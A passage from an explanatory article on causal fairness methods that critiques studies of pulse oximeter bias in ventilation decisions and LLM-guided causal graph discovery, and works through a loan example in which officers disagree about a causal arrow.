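| Length of ventilation | 2.3 hours (2.2 to 2.5) | 7.4 hours (6.9 to 7.9) |

On these figures, oxygen measurements make black patients very slightly less likely to be put on a ventilator, but keep them on it for longer. Leaving out M₁, as some earlier research did, changed the size of the effects and could sometimes reverse their direction.

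The confidence intervals look too narrow. Even a percentage based on 4,897 admissions can have a margin of error of more than a point, but the margin for the share of patients ventilated in MIMIC-IV is a tenth of a point. Zhang and colleagues resampled the data 500 times. If their intervals describe the average of the 500 results and not the spread, the true margins are about 22 times as wide, and none of the four effects differs clearly from zero.

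The effect can be computed only if M₁ and M₂ have no unobserved common cause, as Zhang and colleagues point out. This is a demanding assumption in intensive care. An undiagnosed lung disease, for example, would affect both a patient's breathing rate and their oxygen level. The health scores might not reflect the disease, and confidence intervals don't account for the bias that would result.

The effect also does not isolate the faulty device. M₂ includes the patient's true oxygen level, so the effect includes any real differences in oxygen between black and white patients. Zhang and colleagues found longer ventilation for black patients where the oximeter read 90 to 95 percent and was 10 to 20 points too high, as one would expect if the device were the cause. But they found the same pattern in some patients whose readings were 10 to 20 points too low.

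### Asking a language model for the graph

Language models are trained on much text about how variables such as education and income are related, so they might identify arrows that a discovery algorithm misses. Zanna and Sano (2025) tested this in *Uncovering Bias Paths with LLM-guided Causal Discovery*, using artificial data whose true graph they knew. They based the 15 variables on the Adult dataset and connected them with 28 arrows, including direct arrows from sex and race to income. They also added noise and an unobserved common cause.

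Two existing methods rely on the language model alone. One queries it about every pair of variables. The other starts with variables that have no causes and queries it about what each one influences. Zanna and Sano's method chooses which pairs to query based on statistical associations in the data and the model's confidence in its answers.

| Method | Arrows proposed | Proposed arrows that were correct | True arrows found |
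|---|---|---|---|
| PC (discovery algorithm) | 33 | 35% | 42% |
| GES (discovery algorithm) | 44 | 37% | 58% |
| Language model, every pair | 69 | 33% | 81% |
| Language model, from causes to effects | 64 | 33% | 75% |
| Zanna and Sano's method | 17 | 79% | 46% |

Both methods that rely on the language model alone added a false arrow from age to income. The two discovery algorithms missed the direct arrows from sex and race. Only Zanna and Sano's method found both direct arrows without adding the false one from age.

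However, their method missed more than half of the true arrows, and on a medical network with 221 variables it found fewer than 8 percent. For a path condition, missing a true arrow is more dangerous than including a false one. If a false arrow makes an acceptable predictor look suspect, someone will probably investigate, but a missing arrow can hide a forbidden path, so the predictor passes and nobody looks further.

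The results may also overstate how well the method works. Zanna and Sano tuned their method and reported its best configurations, which requires already knowing the true graph. They drew that graph partly from published research on fairness, which was probably in the language model's training data, so matching the graph does not show that the model would be right about a less familiar population. They warn that a model may propose arrows that reflect stereotypes. They also could not reproduce the accuracy that earlier researchers reported for the existing methods, and suggest changes to the language model as one reason.

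Language models have improved greatly since these tests, so current ones would probably make fewer mistakes. But a better model's answers would still reflect what people believe about sex and income in general, and the names of the variables don't show how a particular lender's applicants came to be in the data. Berarducci and colleagues use a language model only to write the report, after the user has chosen the confounders and mediators and ordinary software has computed the effects. When they had the model analyse the records of 395 students by itself, it got the total effect wrong.

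### People with different causal models

If the data don't settle the graph, reasonable people may still disagree about it. In *Implementing Causal Perception*, Álvarez (2026) simulated two loan officers evaluating the same applicants from the German credit dataset. Both believe that sex influences people's finances and the loans they ask for, but only officer 1 believes that it also affects creditworthiness directly. Álvarez fitted each officer's model to 700 applicants and used it to decide on the other 300, approving anyone with at least a 70 percent predicted chance of being a good risk.

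| | Officer 1 (direct arrow) | Officer 2 (no direct arrow) |
|---|---|---|
| Women approved | 24.0% | 43.8% |
| Men approved | 83.3% | 60.8% |
| Accuracy of ranking (chance is 0.5) | 0.563 | 0.555 |

The officers made different decisions on 65 of the 300 applicants. Their models were almost equally accurate, and neither was much better than chance, so accuracy is no reason to prefer either. The estimated weight of the disputed arrow was 0.383 (standard error 0.19), only just distinguishable from zero.

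Álvarez concludes that bias depends on the causal model used to judge it. The experiment does not quite show this, because each officer used a different predictor. The approval rates differ because the officers approved different people, and anyone can count those approvals without a causal model.

In a simpler example, the same predictor passes under one model and fails under another. A lender approves everyone who owns a home. Let A be religion. Sixty percent of applicants with A = 1 own a home, compared with 40 percent of those with A = 0. One officer believes that religion influences home ownership, because some religions forbid borrowing at interest. The other believes that region explains the difference. In the second officer's model, half of the applicants come from each of two regions. In one region, 75 percent of applicants have A = 1 and 70 percent own a home, while in the other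 the figures are 25 and 30 percent. Religion makes no difference to home ownership within a region. Among applicants with A = 1, the share of owners is then 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 60 percent, as in the records.

| | Religion influences home ownership | Region influences both |
|---|---|---|
| Observed approval rates (A = 1 / A = 0) | 60% / 40% | 60% / 40% |
| Approval rates under do(A = 1) / do(A = 0) | 60% / 40% | 50% / 50% |
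| Path condition, no designated mediator | Fails | Holds |
| Path condition, home ownership designated | Holds | Holds |

Both officers know exactly how the lender makes its decisions and agree on every number in the records. They disagree only about the arrow from religion to home ownership.

Álvarez treats such models as worldviews and avoids calling any one of them true. But the officers here disagree about a fact, so they could look for evidence. If the lender recorded each applicant's region, the second officer would expect the gap in home ownership to vanish within regions. If the gap remained, that officer's model would be wrong, although another unobserved cause might still explain it. Alternatively, the officers could agree that home ownership is a legitimate basis for lending. The path condition would then hold under both models, and the officers would no longer have to settle what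 causes the gap.
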